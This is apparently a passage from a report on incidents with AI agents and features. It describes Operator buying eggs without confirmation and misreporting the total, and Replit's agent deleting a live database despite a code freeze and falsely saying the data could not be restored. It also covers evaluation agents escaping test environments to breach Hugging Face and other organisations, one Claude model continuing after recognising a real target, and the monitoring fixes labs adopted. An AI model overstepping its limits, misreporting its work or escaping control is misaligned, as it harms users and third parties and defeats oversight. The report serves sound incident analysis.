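Causation will be difficult to prove because, even if a transcript contains a reply that no careful person would have sent, a court must also consider what would have happened without it. To blame memory in particular, a plaintiff would have to show that details carried over from earlier conversations changed the replies at issue. The plaintiffs can request records through discovery, in which each side has to give the other relevant evidence. Those records might show what ChatGPT had stored and what staff knew at the time,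 neither of which OpenAI has published.

The trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab was too small to detect a rare harm, so it doesn't refute these claims. The lawsuits describe severe cases in detail, but they can't show how common such cases are among hundreds of millions of users.

OpenAI had listed emotional reliance as a risk in the system card for its voice mode, but its launch post on memory mentioned neither dependence nor delusions. The lawsuits therefore concern harms that OpenAI had partly foreseen, but mainly as risks of voice mode.

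### Purchases and deletions by agents

Reports about agents often mix three kinds of event. In a demonstrated weakness, a researcher stages a failure to show that it's possible. In a near miss, an agent makes a mistake in real use, but someone notices before it does damage. In an actual loss, someone loses money, data or privacy. Rehberger's planted memories and the resignation letter that OpenAI's automated attacker got an agent to send were both demonstrated weaknesses, since researchers staged the attacks on test accounts.

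The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025) documents an early, small financial loss. In February 2025 the technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, which had a $20 minimum order, and then switched to Instacart, where it bought a dozen for $13.19 and added a tip, a priority fee and other charges. Fowler had logged in to the grocery service so that Operator could search it, which also gave the agent access to a saved credit card.

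The total was $31.43, but Operator reported it as $19.68. Fowler learned of the purchase from a phone alert. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before any purchase, and admitted that it had fallen short of its safeguards here. The company said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations".

OpenAI had measured this hazard. In its July 2025 figures, the version of Operator based on GPT-4o asked for confirmation in 90.8% of the cases where it should have. If that rate applied to purchases, and each confirmation were independent of the others, a user whose agent reached ten checkouts would have about a 62% chance of at least one purchase going through without being asked to confirm it. The true risk was probably lower, because OpenAI attributed many of the apparent failures to faults in its test. Even a much lower failure rate would regularly produce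 unwanted purchases once many people used the agent.

The same article describes a near miss. Operator told Fowler that a cheaper internet plan would cost $13 a month. Fowler was suspicious of the price, checked the browser and saw that the plan was $13 less than the current one; the agent had overlooked a minus sign. A user who trusted the agent might have switched plans, and would probably have blamed the internet company for the bill.

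In a more serious case in July 2025, Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs software, deleted a live database while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the agent, according to Fortune (2025). The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a "code freeze", under which nothing was supposed to change. The agent also told him he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and recovered it.

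The loss was therefore temporary, but the agent's false report could have made it permanent. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it generated an apology that described panicking. The apology is poor evidence of why the agent deleted the data, because a language model can write a plausible confession whatever the cause. Replit's subsequent changes are more useful evidence. The company separated development databases from those used by the live product, improved its tools for restoring data, and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

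Software engineers ordinarily keep development and live databases separate to guard against mistakes by human programmers. The separation also keeps an agent working in development from reaching live data, whatever it does, whereas Lemkin's code freeze was an instruction that the agent could ignore. The software engineer Vanlightly noted that a few days after Lemkin's incident, Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line agent, deleted the files of a user who was trying it out.

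Replit's agent and Gemini CLI run commands and don't need to read a screen, so they aren't computer-use agents in the strict sense. But like computer-use agents, they may change the wrong thing when they have permission to make changes. OpenAI had measured such mistakes for Operator and Anthropic had mentioned them for Claude, but neither launch document could provide much information about the risk to a company's live database.

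Much of the public evidence of leaks by released agents comes from researchers' demonstrations, including the prompt injection weaknesses that outsiders reported in Perplexity's browser. A real leak would be easy to miss, because an agent that sends a document to a stranger may still finish its task normally, and the user wouldn't get an alert like the one from Fowler's credit card. Some of the best-documented cases of AI agents taking private data come from tests of models before release.

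### Safety tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating for their hacking abilities escaped their test environment. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some private test material to a public page. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release.

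Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. In the most serious one, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they had it because of a misunderstanding with the outside company that ran the test environment.

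Six of Anthropic's runs were involved, about one in 23,500. A reviewer reading 1,000 random runs would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one. The two organisations Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusion. Anthropic found the cases only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, so other labs may have similar incidents in their records.

Both companies ran these tests without some of their products' safeguards to find out what the underlying models could do. This is a sensible way to measure a capability, but the tested model may be more dangerous than the one customers get. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during this kind of evaluation could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

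OpenAI had warnings before the worst of the incident. One of its teams had noticed unauthorised internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on duty decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI estimated that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company had that kind of monitoring in 2026 but hadn't applied it to these evaluations.

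OpenAI has since isolated its test environments more strictly and restricted their internet access. It now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company also paused some training and is teaching its models to stop or ask for clarification when a task turns out to be impossible. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI is watching more closely which tools the agents use.

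Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. It has committed to continuous monitoring of evaluation records, better tools for investigating them and stricter checks on the companies that supply its test environments. It was also arranging a review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. That description is fair for much of what happened, since the models had been given a hacking exercise and false information about where they were. It is less convincing for Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised that it had reached a real company but continued. The newest of the three models stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic rightly cautioned that three uncontrolled incidents can't establish a trend.

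Unlike the volunteers in Anthropic's Chrome pilot, the organisations affected had not agreed to take part in a test. The usual argument for testing before launch, that a failure in the laboratory can't hurt the public, holds for agents with advanced hacking skills only if the laboratory is secure. Evaluators therefore have to analyse the hazards of the test as well as those of the product. Launch documents may not cover the risks of testing, because these can arise months before a launch or with a model that the lab never releases.

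### Comparison with image generators

The incidents with released products can be placed on the same scale as those with image generators.

| Product | Hazard | Treatment at launch |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's preset voices | Resemblance to a famous person | Named for customers' voices in Voice Engine, but not in the casting criteria for the presets |
| GPT-4o voice mode | Imitation of the user's voice | Measured |
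| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Flattery | Omitted, though staff had discussed it |
| GPT-4o voice mode | Emotional dependence | Named |
| ChatGPT memory | Emotional dependence and delusions | Omitted |
| Operator | Unrequested purchases and other mistakes | Measured |
| Operator and Claude's computer use | Prompt injection | Measured by OpenAI, named by Anthropic |

The match between what labs tested and what later went wrong was closest for agents. OpenAI tested Operator for unconfirmed purchases, and Operator later made one for Fowler. The test gave OpenAI and users some idea of how often to expect such purchases, but it didn't prevent this one. By contrast, several of the worst incidents with image generators involved either a company that had published no tests of the feature or a use that the company's rules allowed.

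Most of the serious image incidents began with users who wanted to make abusive pictures, and the victims were other people. In the flattery episode and the lawsuits, users themselves were at risk, though they were generally using the product as intended. Safety tests aimed mainly at malicious users, as OpenAI's were in April 2025, are better suited to the first kind of harm.

Nobody has estimated the number of incidents with voice modes, memory features or agents in a way comparable to the count of Grok's images. The known agent cases come disproportionately from people with an audience. Fowler had a newspaper column, and Lemkin posted about the deleted database on social media as it happened. Someone without an audience who lost $31 to an agent would more likely have asked the shop for a refund than publicized the loss.
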